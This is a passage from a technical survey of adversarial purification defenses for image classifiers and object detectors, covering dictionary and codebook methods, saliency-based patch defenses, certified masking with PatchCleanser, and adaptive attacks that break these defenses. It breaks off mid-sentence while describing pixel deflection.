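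Against BPDA on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' method outperformed the other purifiers, beating DIPDefend by about 10 percentage points at the larger budgets. But they report results after only 15 attack steps, far fewer than Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had needed. They also replaced the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients, which may be the kind of poor approximation that Tramèr and colleagues warned about.

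An attacker can also exploit the preference for natural-looking structure. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) fits the network to a picture while pushing the classifier toward a wrong answer. The resulting perturbations survive image deformations at least as well as those from earlier attacks. They also resemble natural image content instead of high-frequency noise, so a purifier that keeps whatever looks natural would probably not remove them.

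### An autoencoder for object detection

Researchers are still publishing denoisers trained on pixel error. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) placed a very small autoencoder in front of YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. The encoder has a single convolutional layer and halves the picture's width and height. They trained the autoencoder only on unperturbed vehicle pictures from COCO, a standard detection dataset.

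Object detection studies report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches a threshold. The main score is an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Pictures | Main mAP | mAP at 0.5 | mAP at 0.75 |
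|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| Attacked | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| Attacked, then cleaned | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

Song and colleagues report that the main score rose 3.7% relative to the attacked score, recovering about 5% of what the attack had taken away. Boxes were placed slightly less precisely, which they attribute to detail lost in the reconstruction. They did not report a score for unaltered pictures passed through the autoencoder, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining loss comes from the attack and how much from blurring.

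The attack was also mild. It added Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, and used no gradients from either network. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither gradient-based attacks nor attackers who knew about the autoencoder. They repeat the argument that random and non-differentiable transformations are hard to circumvent, more than seven years after BPDA and EOT defeated the transformations they cite.

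## Rebuilding an image from a dictionary of clean patches, 2018 onward

Some purifiers assemble their output from small pieces taken beforehand from clean images, as image quilting does. Researchers call the pieces atoms and the collection a dictionary. Denoisers and super-resolution networks instead calculate each output pixel from an input that an attacker may have altered. *Denoising Dictionary Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations* applied the dictionary approach in January 2018, and a method called D3 followed a month later.

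### How D3 rebuilds an image

In *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel (2018) aimed to reduce the number of directions in which an attacker can change the purified image. An image with d pixel values can change in d independent directions. If the purified image can change in only m directions near a given input, earlier theory suggests that the smallest successful perturbation could grow by a factor of up to √(d/m). For separate patches of P by P pixels, each rebuilt from κ dictionary atoms, this maximum factor is P/√κ, which equals 8 for 16 by 16 pixel patches and four atoms.

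This calculation assumes that the patches don't overlap, but D3's overlap by 75%, so there are about 16 times as many. If each contributes its own directions, the factor falls to 2.

D3 fills its first dictionary as follows:

1. Pick a training image at random and compute a saliency map, here the size of the classifier's gradient at each pixel.
2. Draw a patch at random, favoring salient areas.
3. Find the atom that matches the patch best. If the error is more than 85% of the patch's length, scale the patch to unit length and add it to the dictionary. Otherwise, discard it.
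4. Repeat until the dictionary is full.

The third step keeps the atoms at least 58 degrees apart, so a small perturbation is less likely to change which one fits best. Favoring salient areas raised classification accuracy by 4% compared with drawing patches uniformly.

To clean an image, D3 uses a variant of matching pursuit, a standard method for describing a signal with a few atoms. It computes the dot product of the patch p with every atom, which measures how strongly they match, and selects the atom s with the largest dot product a, ignoring the sign. It then updates the output q and the patch:

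q ← q + a·s, p ← p − a·s

The new p is the residual, the part not yet rebuilt. D3 repeats the step on the residual, using a second dictionary built from the residuals of clean patches, and so on for κ steps. Finally, it averages the rebuilt patches where they overlap.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tuned the method with two quick measurements: the matching rate, which is the share of patches that come out nearly the same with and without an attack, and the reconstruction quality, which is how close the output is to a clean input. With two atoms per patch, a separate dictionary for the residuals gave a matching rate of 0.88, versus 0.80 for a single shared dictionary, and slightly better quality. More atoms improved the quality but lowered the matching rate. Larger patches had the opposite effect.

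### One patch by hand

A patch of four pixels shows how the selection works. Measure brightness from mid-gray, so that negative values are darker, and take three atoms of unit length:

- flat: (½, ½, ½, ½)
- edge: (½, ½, −½, −½)
- stripes: (½, −½, ½, −½)

The table shows one pursuit step for a clean patch and two perturbed versions of it. No pixel in the perturbed versions differs from the clean patch by more than four brightness levels.

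| Input patch | Flat | Edge | Stripes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (40, 40, 2, 2) | 42 | 38 | 0 | (21, 21, 21, 21) |
| First perturbation: (44, 36, 6, 0) | 43 | 37 | 7 | (21.5, 21.5, 21.5, 21.5) |
| Second perturbation: (44, 44, −2, −2) | 42 | 46 | 0 | (23, 23, −23, −23) |

With the first perturbation, (4, −4, 4, −2), the flat atom is still the best match. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 7.2 but shifts the output by only 1, so reconstruction removes most of it.

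The second perturbation, (4, 4, −4, −4), makes the edge atom the best match. The perturbation has length 8, but the output moves by about 62, nearly eight times as much. A change of three levels per pixel would have been enough to switch the best match to the edge atom.

A second pursuit step with the same atoms would remove this jump. The clean patch would become 42 times the flat atom plus 38 times the edge atom, which is exactly (40, 40, 2, 2). But the second perturbed patch would also be reproduced exactly, including the whole perturbation. Using more atoms therefore prevents such jumps but also preserves more of the attack.

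D3 averages overlapping patches, which makes the jumps smaller. Most pixels lie in 16 patches, so a switch in one patch has only a sixteenth of its full effect on them. The attacker then has to switch many neighboring patches in compatible ways.

### D3 on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on D3's output and scaled every perturbation so that its Euclidean length was 0.06 of the image's. Their black-box attacker used a separately trained ResNet-50 and didn't know about D3. The gray-box attacker had the fine-tuned network's weights but didn't know about D3. The white-box attacker had the weights and knew about D3. The table gives accuracy in percent.

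| Attacker | Atoms per dictionary | Atoms per patch | No attack | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 40,000 | 5 | 71.8 | 63.1 | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| Black-box | 10,000 | 4 | 69.0 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 67.1 |
| Gray-box | 40,000 | 5 | 71.8 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 67.3 |
| Gray-box | 10,000 | 4 | 69.0 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 67.1 |
| White-box, randomized D3 | 40,000 | 5 | 70.8 | 27.5 | 27.1 | 54.5 |
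| White-box, randomized D3 | 10,000 | 4 | 68.2 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 56.9 |

D3 did about as well as quilting in the black-box setting and much better in the gray-box setting, where quilting had kept only 34.5% accuracy under DeepFool. The smaller dictionary with fewer atoms per patch lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 percentage points but raised accuracy under gray-box DeepFool by 5.7 points.

For the white-box test, the researchers computed gradients at the purified image and added the resulting perturbation to the original, a method they equate with BPDA. DeepFool reduced accuracy to 13.0%. They then randomized D3 by limiting each patch to a random fifth of the atoms and choosing at random between the two best matches at each step. The last two rows give the results for this randomized version.

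Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contrast D3's 34.4% accuracy under attack with the 0% that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured for quilting, and suggest that D3's reduction in dimension is partly responsible. But the attack on quilting averaged over random draws and succeeded with perturbations a sixth as large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't describe averaging over D3's random choices. They also enlarged a finished DeepFool perturbation, which is a weaker test than searching the whole perturbation budget. The 34.4% is therefore a loose upper bound on D3's accuracy under attack, and no outside group appears to have published an adaptive test of D3.

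### SymDNN: a codebook for small devices

*SymDNN* (Dey, Dasgupta and Chakrabarti, 2022) is a simpler purifier designed for phones and embedded systems. It cuts the image into patches as small as 2 by 2 pixels and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook. The entries are the centroids, or averages, of groups of patches from clean training images. K-means clustering forms these groups by alternating between assigning each patch to the nearest centroid and recalculating the centroids. For ImageNet, this meant clustering 5.6 billion patches.

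With 2,048 centroids, an 11-bit number can replace four pixel values totalling 32 bits, so the coded image is about a third of the original size. Looking up the centroids and rebuilding the image took 0.5 milliseconds and at most 44 MB of memory. By comparison, one adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10 took up 705 MB.

SymDNN has little effect on clean accuracy. A WideResNet classifier scored 71.95% on ImageNet without it, 71.73% with 2,048 centroids and 70.61% with 512. An optional version picks at random among the 25 nearest centroids.

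Dey and colleagues ran their own adaptive test on CIFAR-10, where BPDA reduced accuracy to 23% at 8/255 and 42% at 4/255. They argue that the codebook is impractical for an attacker to approximate because it is learned from so many patches. But a white-box attacker already has the codebook, and BPDA with the identity function only requires the output to resemble the input, which the nearly unchanged ImageNet accuracy suggests it does. Dey and colleagues also argue that EOT would take too much computation against the random version, but the same argument had already failed for random resizing and padding.

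AutoAttack was stronger than BPDA. With full knowledge of SymDNN, it left 21% accuracy at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. Without that knowledge, it left only 10% at 8/255 in the same table, a sign of gradient masking. Another table gives 49% for what seems to be the same setting, so the results are hard to rely on.

### The attacker chooses the pieces

The argument for these methods is that an image rebuilt from clean patches should be clean. Dey and colleagues expect their reconstruction to remove adversarial changes because the centroids come from clean images. Guo and colleagues made a similar argument for quilting.

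Only quilting's output consists entirely of clean pixels, because SymDNN's centroids are averages of many patches and D3 multiplies each atom by a number calculated from the input. A perturbation can therefore affect D3's output without changing which atoms are chosen, as the first perturbation in the example did.

A more serious problem is that the purifier's choice of pieces depends on the input, which the attacker controls. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 37,600 of SymDNN's small patches, counting the color channels separately, and the purifier has 2,048 options for each. Pieces that small can form almost any picture, including an adversarial one. A codebook detailed enough to preserve natural texture can probably also reproduce a perturbation of several brightness levels, at least on average.

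Recent evidence about this kind of selection comes from image tokenizers, networks that turn an image into a list of codes from a learned codebook, usually for use by a larger model. A tokenizer matches codes to its internal features instead of to raw pixels, and it isn't usually designed as a defense. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) point out that a tiny shift in these features can switch the nearest code, just as a small change in pixel values can switch the patch in quilting. Attacks that passed gradients straight through this choice, with perturbations of size 2/255, reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok from 67.3% to 0%.

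In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to purification, in which a decoder turns the codes back into an image before a classifier makes a diagnosis. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Without an attack, the four tokenizers averaged between 0.847 and 0.954 over three types of medical image. An attack through the whole system reduced AUC to 0.013 or less for all four, so the classifier ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. The attack could change each pixel by at most one brightness level (2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1).

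The number of changed codes was a poor measure of the damage. For the tokenizer MedITok, an attack on the diagnosis changed 81% of the codes and reduced AUC from 0.954 to 0.000. Another attack, whose objective ignored the diagnosis and gave no further reward for movement once a code had changed, altered 99% of the codes but left AUC at 0.951. D3's matching rate similarly counts how many pieces stay the same, so it may be a poor measure of the damage from an attacker who chooses the changes carefully.

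### Smaller dictionaries and coarser codes

Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, argued that D3's tens of thousands of atoms include fine detail that can rebuild the perturbation, so they used only 64 small filters. They rebuilt each image as a weighted sum of these filters, which can appear anywhere in the image, with most of the weights at zero. Because 64 filters can't describe every kind of photograph well, they sorted images into clusters and learned a separate set of filters for each. Adding filters raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack.

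In the black-box setting used for D3, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.1% without an attack and 68.5% under DeepFool. BPDA reduced it to 1%. On CIFAR-10, the method kept 42% accuracy against perturbations of about 8/255, but only when combined with adversarial training. Sun and colleagues also attacked the selection directly by perturbing the filter weights and building an image from them. Even one step of FGSM reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 25.15%.

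In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) restricted both the number of atoms used for each patch and their weights. Like the earlier *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), their method learns a large patch dictionary from clean images. It keeps the 15 strongest matches for each patch, discards any below a threshold, and replaces each remaining match with its sign multiplied by a fixed number for that atom. A decoder then restores the image size for a classifier trained jointly with it. Because the decoder doesn't have to produce a recognizable picture, the method can't be added to an existing classifier as a purifier.

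The threshold depends on how far an attacker can move a match. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the dot product with an atom d changes by at most ε‖d‖₁, where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the atom's absolute values. For the flat atom above, this sum is 2, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to four levels can move the match by at most 8. If the threshold is above this maximum, the attacker can't reverse the sign of a match that survives it. The attacker can still switch atoms on and off, which is how Bakiskan and colleagues explain the successful attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) studies a safety margin called the encoder gap, which prevents such changes if it is large enough relative to the perturbation.

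Bakiskan and colleagues tested their method much more thoroughly than D3 or SymDNN were tested. They tried several stand-ins for the missing gradients, let gradients pass through the 30 strongest matches instead of 15, started each attack from 100 random points, and added attacks that need no gradients. The table compares their method's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with that of a classifier adversarially trained for the maximum-change limit.

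| Attack | Sparse coding | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.45 | 79.41 |
| Maximum change of 8/255 | 37.33 | 43.27 |
| Euclidean length of 0.6 | 60.47 | 52.09 |
| Sum of absolute changes of 30 | 47.13 | 19.98 |

The method did worse than adversarial training under the limit it was designed for, but better under the other two. In a version that kept two matches per patch, increasing the number of starting points from 10 to 100 reduced accuracy from 47.89% to 37.48%, so an even longer search might also lower the figures in the table.

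### Rebuilding a patch from its surroundings

*Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes IMPure, a method that uses no dictionary and prevents an altered patch from determining its own replacement. A network masks a group of 16-by-16-pixel patches, predicts them from the remaining patches, and repeats this with each group until it has replaced the whole image.

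Masking a patch by erasing it completely prevents its own perturbation from reaching the new version of the patch. But erasure also removes the most information, and in Liu and colleagues' comparison it gave the worst accuracy on clean images and under most attacks. They therefore used random noise on the pixels and internal features, which may let some of the perturbation through. Similar patches elsewhere in the image can also carry similar perturbations. To prepare the network for this, the researchers randomly mixed adversarial material back into its output during training.

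With perturbations limited to 16/255, IMPure raised Inception-v3's accuracy under PGD from 0.04% to 75.00%, compared with 42.40% for wavelet denoising and super-resolution. Its lowest score was 58.52%, under an attack that combines momentum with random resizing. The classifier had labeled all the test images correctly when they were unaltered, and IMPure lowered its accuracy on these unaltered images from 100% to 87.30%.

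The training set contained adversarial images from all nine attacks used in the test. In a separate experiment with a ResNet, Liu and colleagues trained on three attacks and tested on others. Accuracy was 72.64% under one stronger variant of PGD but 47.46% under the momentum and resizing attack.

The IMPure paper calls these tests black-box, although the attacker knew the classifier's weights and was unaware only of the purifier. It reports no adaptive attack. IMPure consists of ordinary neural networks, so an attacker could run PGD on the whole system, as with the guided denoiser, and average over any random noise.

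## Weakening suspicious or salient regions, 2018 onward

The purifiers described so far clean every part of the image in the same way. In 2018, several groups began to treat regions differently according to how suspicious or important they looked. Many of their methods use a saliency map, which scores how much each region attracts attention or affects the classifier's output, but they use it in opposite ways for different attacks.

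An adversarial patch works by dominating the classifier's decision, so the most salient region of an attacked image is probably the patch, and a purifier built for patches weakens that region. A faint perturbation spreads over the whole image, so the most salient region probably contains the object that the classifier has to recognize. A purifier built for faint perturbations therefore spares that region and cleans the background more strongly. It can preserve a patch if the image contains one, while a purifier built for patches can damage the object when the perturbation is faint.

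### Patches as watermarks

An image with an adversarial patch has the form

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p can take any pixel values. Most early defenses faced the same two attacks. Adversarial Patch, by Brown and colleagues, produces a single pattern that an attacker can print and place in many different scenes. It has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. LaVAN, by Karmon and colleagues, computes a patch for one image at one position and can succeed with 2% of the area.

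Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, compared a visible adversarial patch to a watermark on a photograph. If the defender knows where the patch is, inpainting can remove it by filling the region from its edge inward, estimating each missing pixel from its known neighbors. This restored the correct label for at least 97% of images when a LaVAN patch covered 2% of the image, and for about 70% when it covered a quarter.

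Defenders rarely know the location, so Hayes also designed a version that looks for the patch:

1. Compute a saliency map for the predicted label by tracing that label's score back to the pixels.
2. Keep the pixels whose saliency exceeds a threshold.
3. Close small holes between these pixels, and discard any connected region whose area is below a second threshold.
4. Set the remaining regions to black.

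This version, which does no inpainting, relies on the observation that influential pixels cluster densely around a patch but are more scattered in natural images.

Hayes tested the defense on 400 ImageNet photographs with a VGG-19 classifier. Against LaVAN patches that pushed the classifier to at least 90% confidence in a chosen label, it recovered 98.0% of images when the patch covered 2% of the image, 67.2% at 10% and 15.3% at 25%. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, the defense recovered only 63.0% of images with 2% patches. Unlike a faint perturbation, a patch that barely succeeds is harder to remove, because it leaves a weaker trace in the saliency map.

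The defense also damages clean images. In Hayes's test, VGG-19's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74.2% to 65.4%. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, repeated the test with Inception-v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and accuracy fell from 75.61% to 52.77%. They point out that the saliency map of an unaltered image highlights the object itself, which the defense then blacks out. With a LaVAN patch covering 2% of the image, accuracy was 67.70%, well above the 52.77% without an attack, apparently because the patch drew the defense away from the object.

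Hayes found a way around the defense too. Simply running the attack on the defended classifier failed, because the defense blacked out the patch once it became salient enough, and the attacker learned nothing more. The successful attack still changed only 2% of the pixels but scattered them to avoid forming a dense cluster. The defense recovered 91.2% of images when the pixels lay within 5% of the image area, 29.9% when they lay within 25%, and 4.6% when they could lie anywhere. A sticker on a real object can't produce such scattered changes, but someone who uploads an image file can change any pixel, as Hayes acknowledges.

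### Local Gradients Smoothing

Naseer and colleagues looked for patches in the image itself instead of in the classifier's response to it. The patches that LaVAN and Adversarial Patch produce resemble colored noise, with sharp changes between neighboring pixels. Local Gradients Smoothing measures these changes and weakens the regions where they are concentrated. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the gradient of the classifier's loss.

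1. At each pixel, compute the size of the change in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b: G = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²).
2. Rescale the results to run from 0 to 1 across the image: g = (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min).
3. Divide the map g into blocks of 15 by 15 pixels that overlap by 5. If the average of g in a block is 0.1 or less, set g to zero throughout that block.
4. Multiply each pixel value by 1 − λg, with λg limited to the range 0 to 1. The strongest setting in the tests was λ = 2.3.

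Suppose the sharpest change in an image is 200 brightness levels and the smallest is zero. A textured block in which the change averages 60 levels has an average g of 0.3, so the method weakens it. Despite its name, the method does this by darkening pixels, not blurring them. A pixel in this block with a brightness of 180 and a change of 60 is multiplied by 1 − 2.3 × 0.3 = 0.31, which reduces its brightness to about 56. Any pixel in the block with a change of 87 levels or more turns black.

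A smooth block in which the change averages 10 levels has an average g of 0.05, so the method leaves it unchanged. A clear outline in an otherwise flat block can also survive. If 30 of the 225 pixels lie on an edge with g = 0.6, the average is only 0.08. But dense natural texture, such as foliage or gravel, can exceed the threshold, and the method then treats it like an attack. According to *Jujutsu* (2021), both this method and Hayes's wrongly flag many harmless images whose natural features exceed the thresholds.

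The table gives Inception-v3's accuracy in percent under LaVAN, with patches near the border of the image and an attacker who ignored the defense.

| Cleaning step | No attack | Patch of 2% | Patch of 3% | Patch of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing, λ = 2.3 | 71.05 | 70.90 | 69.84 | 69.37 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing, λ = 1.5 | 72.72 | 67.68 | 64.13 | 55.67 |
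| Hayes's defense | 52.77 | 67.70 | 66.19 | 64.57 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 70.59 | 63.90 | 62.15 | 59.81 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.51 | 52.84 | 46.25 | 37.19 |
| Total variation, weight 30 | 73.85 | 12.79 | 3.53 | 1.04 |
| Three-bit rounding | 72.83 | 13.40 | 3.89 | 1.25 |

Total variation minimization and rounding did almost nothing, since they remove small changes and a patch consists of large ones.

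Naseer and colleagues also ran an adaptive test with BPDA on 1,000 images. The attack produced the attacker's chosen label for 88% of undefended images, but for only 18% with Local Gradients Smoothing and 25.6% with Hayes's defense. They concluded that Local Gradients Smoothing resists BPDA because it suppresses the patch almost to zero, which limits what the attacker can do.

### White-box attacks on both defenses

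Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, showed that this resistance came from using an attack that didn't account for the defense. They used the same classifiers as the original papers and mostly reproduced the reported accuracy when the attack ignored the defense. They then made the attack account for the defense, using square patches confined to the image corners. The table gives accuracy in percent.

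| Defense | Attack | 42 by 42 pixels | 52 by 52 pixels | 60 by 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Ignores the defense | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Includes the defense | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Hayes's defense | Ignores the defense | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Hayes's defense | Includes the defense | 13 | 8 | 5 |

BPDA with the identity function was enough to defeat Hayes's defense. The identity function passes a gradient back even to pixels that the defense blacked out, which may be why this attack kept making progress where Hayes's direct attack had stalled.

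Against Local Gradients Smoothing, Chiang and colleagues computed gradients through the smoothing step itself. The division into blocks and the threshold have no useful gradient, but the multiplication by 1 − λg does. When one pixel value x changes, the output x(1 − λg) changes at the rate

(1 − λg) − λx · ∂g/∂x

The identity replaces this expression with 1, which removes the second term, from which the attacker could learn that a smoother pattern would escape the darkening. This probably explains much of the gap between the two tests. Naseer and colleagues also counted only attacks that produced one chosen label, while Chiang and colleagues accepted any wrong label, which is easier to achieve.

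Rescaling the gradients may give an attacker another way to evade the method. In the example above, a patch whose changes average 30 levels has an average g of 0.15, so the method darkens it. If the attacker puts a white pixel next to black ones, the sharpest change in the image can rise from 200 to about 360 levels. The patch's average g then falls to about 0.08, below the threshold, so the method no longer darkens it.

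### Combining texture with saliency

Cheng and Wang (2022), in *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing*, tried to reduce damage to harmless texture by weakening a region only if it is both textured and salient. They computed how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's top five classes and kept the pixels with an above-average effect. They then shrank the selected area twice and expanded it three times to remove stray pixels and close gaps. Finally, they applied Local Gradients Smoothing only inside that area.

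Cheng and Wang tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images with a patch in the top right corner. On VGG-16 with λ = 3.5, the saliency map raised accuracy on unaltered images from 64.28% to 68.20%, while the undefended classifier reached 72.24%. Accuracy under the smallest LaVAN patch rose from 62.32% to 66.50%. On Inception-v3, the map made almost no difference. Cheng and Wang explain that a less successful attack attracts less of the classifier's attention, so the map locates the patch less precisely.

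A variant that uses saliency as a continuous weight instead of a binary mask was much less reliable. Under the Adversarial Patch attack, VGG-16's accuracy was 24.02% with this variant, 63.36% with the masked version and 60.88% with plain Local Gradients Smoothing.

Cheng and Wang's experiments also cast doubt on the idea behind all three versions. When they started the attack from a picture of the target class instead of random noise, the patch had far fewer sharp changes and fooled the classifier slightly better by the attack's measure. An attacker can therefore get a smoother patch without knowing anything about the defense.

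They nevertheless report that their methods withstand a white-box attacker. When they retrained LaVAN with the purifier in its objective, it produced no effective patch and in some cases reduced the patch to zero. Chiang and colleagues had already broken plain Local Gradients Smoothing with a gradient-based attack, so this result is more likely a failure of the optimization than evidence of robustness.

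### Several patches at once

A saliency map may highlight only one of several patches. Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, designed a purifier that makes no assumption about their number and needs no access to the classifier. Total-variation resurfacing divides each color channel of a 224 by 224 pixel image into 64 blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. It adds up the differences between neighboring pixels in each block and blanks any block whose total exceeds

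Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of the blocks score below Q₁ and a quarter score above Q₃. This is a standard rule for spotting outliers. If Q₁ is 20 and Q₃ is 40, the threshold is 70. A generative network then fills in the blanked blocks.

Sharma and colleagues tested it with ten ready-made patches, each covering 5% to 6% of the image. Averaged over the patches and six classifiers, accuracy under attack rose from 42.4% to 60.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 69.9% to 66.7%. In a smaller test, they placed up to four patches in each of 100 images. The table gives the six classifiers' average accuracy in percent.

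| Defense | No patch | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 41.5 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 66.8 | 58.2 | 43.7 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| Total-variation resurfacing | 66.8 | 61.7 | 49.7 | 37.3 | 22.8 |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the low accuracy with four patches to how much of the picture the patches hide. The outlier rule may also contribute. A patch covering 5% of the image is about 50 pixels wide and touches between four and nine blocks, so four separate patches can touch 16 to 36 of the 64 blocks. Once patches touch more than a quarter of the blocks, Q₃ is the score of a patched block, and the threshold may rise too high to catch other patched blocks.

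Block size also matters. With blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, the method blanked many clean regions, while blocks of 112 by 112 pixels often did not stand out even when they contained a patch.

None of these patches was trained against the complete system. Sharma and colleagues found little difference between patches trained on the classifier under test and patches trained on other classifiers, which they attribute to the fact that their purifier uses only pixel values. But the outlier rule is easy to calculate, so an attacker who knows it could add a penalty that keeps the patch's total variation below the threshold.

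### Patches that do not stand out

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, describe an attack that removes the conspicuousness these defenses depend on. It scores every possible position for the patch by adding up, over the area it would cover,

importance to the correct label / visibility of a change

Changes are hard to see where neighboring pixels already vary a lot, so the patch tends to land on textured parts of the image that the classifier relies on. The patch starts out identical to the original pixels, and the attack then changes mainly their brightness and saturation while preserving their basic color. A penalty discourages changes where people would notice them.

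Dutta and Zhang list six defenses that rely on patches being salient, including Hayes's and two that use diffusion models, DIFFender and DiffPAD. DIFFender uses text prompts to locate and restore the affected region, while DiffPAD combines super-resolution with inpainting. Dutta and Zhang report that their patches made several leading defenses ineffective. Saliency is a poor guide in this case because the patch may cover the part of the object that was salient before the attack, and blacking it out would remove the evidence for the correct label.

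In its first stage, *DisPatch* (2025) avoids the search by regenerating the whole image. It was designed for object detection and uses an existing diffusion model trained for inpainting. The model receives the image under a checkerboard mask and fills in the hidden squares from the visible ones. A parallel pass reverses the mask, so the two outputs together contain a new version of every square. The shape and position of a patch don't matter for this step. But if a patch is larger than one square, parts of it remain visible in each pass and can influence what the model generates next to them.

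### Masking with a proof

After presenting their attacks, Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified defense against patches, which can prove that no patch of a given size will change the label of a particular test image. For each possible position, they let every pixel in the patch range from 0 to 1 and calculate how far each layer's output could move. The image is certified if the correct class still scores highest in the worst case. The method requires special training and far too much computation for ImageNet.

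Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, obtained a proof of robustness with any existing classifier by covering parts of the image. They choose the masks so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it lies. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch, about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, their formula gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, at six positions in each direction. The positions are at most 33 pixels apart, so neighboring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, which is enough that every 32-pixel patch lies entirely within at least one mask.

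The procedure, called double-masking, goes as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Leave it in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify the results. If they all agree, return their label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label from step 1.

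The proof assumes that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Using the same mask twice counts as a pair, so the classifier must also be right under every single mask. No step can then return a wrong label:

- In step 1, one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label. If all the labels agree, they must all be correct.
- In step 2, one of the second masks hides the patch, even if the mask already in place doesn't. That image gets the correct label, so a unanimous result must be correct.
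- In step 3, suppose the majority label were wrong. The mask that hides the patch would have disagreed with it, and every second mask added to it would have given the correct label. Step 2 would then already have returned that label.

To certify a test image, Xiang and colleagues classify it under all 666 pairs of the 36 masks. They don't need to run any attacks, because the proof covers every pattern the patch could contain, even if the attacker knows the whole defense. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack.

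With a Vision Transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a set of pixel blocks, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defense. For 62.1% of the pictures, the defense guaranteed a correct label against any square patch covering up to 2% of the image. This certified share fell to 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112. The best earlier certified defense had reached 26.0% for patches of up to 2%, with 54.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

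The guarantee depends on an estimate of the patch's size and shape. Overestimating the size barely reduces clean accuracy but gradually lowers the share of images certified, while underestimating it invalidates the guarantee. In a test on 500 images, the certified share was 68.2% for square patches covering 1% of the image and 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. Certification also requires the correct label, so it can be used to count the safe images in a test set but not to confirm that a new photograph is safe. Each image took 672 milliseconds. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered the certified share to 44.3%.

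To handle two patches, the defense's mask set must include every combination of two masks. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of images against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. In the multi-patch test by Sharma and colleagues, PatchCleanser's average accuracy was 45.2% with one patch, 21.3% with two and 2.5% with four. These results are consistent with the proof, because the guarantee for a version designed for one patch doesn't cover several.

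*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double-masking to images with several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified patch defenses for single labels. The proof works only when the attack is confined to a region that a mask can hide, so it does not cover faint perturbations spread across the whole image.

### Sparing the object

Defenses against faint perturbations use saliency to identify the regions to leave alone. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, observed that most attacks spread their changes over the image regardless of where the object is. Classifiers, however, respond mainly to the object and tolerate some random damage to the background.

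Pixel deflection therefore concentrates its changes on the background. It uses a class activation map, which combines the features in the classifier's last convolutional layer to show where the evidence for a class lies. An attack has probably changed the top class, so Prakash and colleagues average the maps of the five most probable classes, giving each class half the weight of the one before. They rescale the result to a maximum of 1. The method then repeats these steps 100 times:

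1. Pick a pixel at random and read its value v on the map.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
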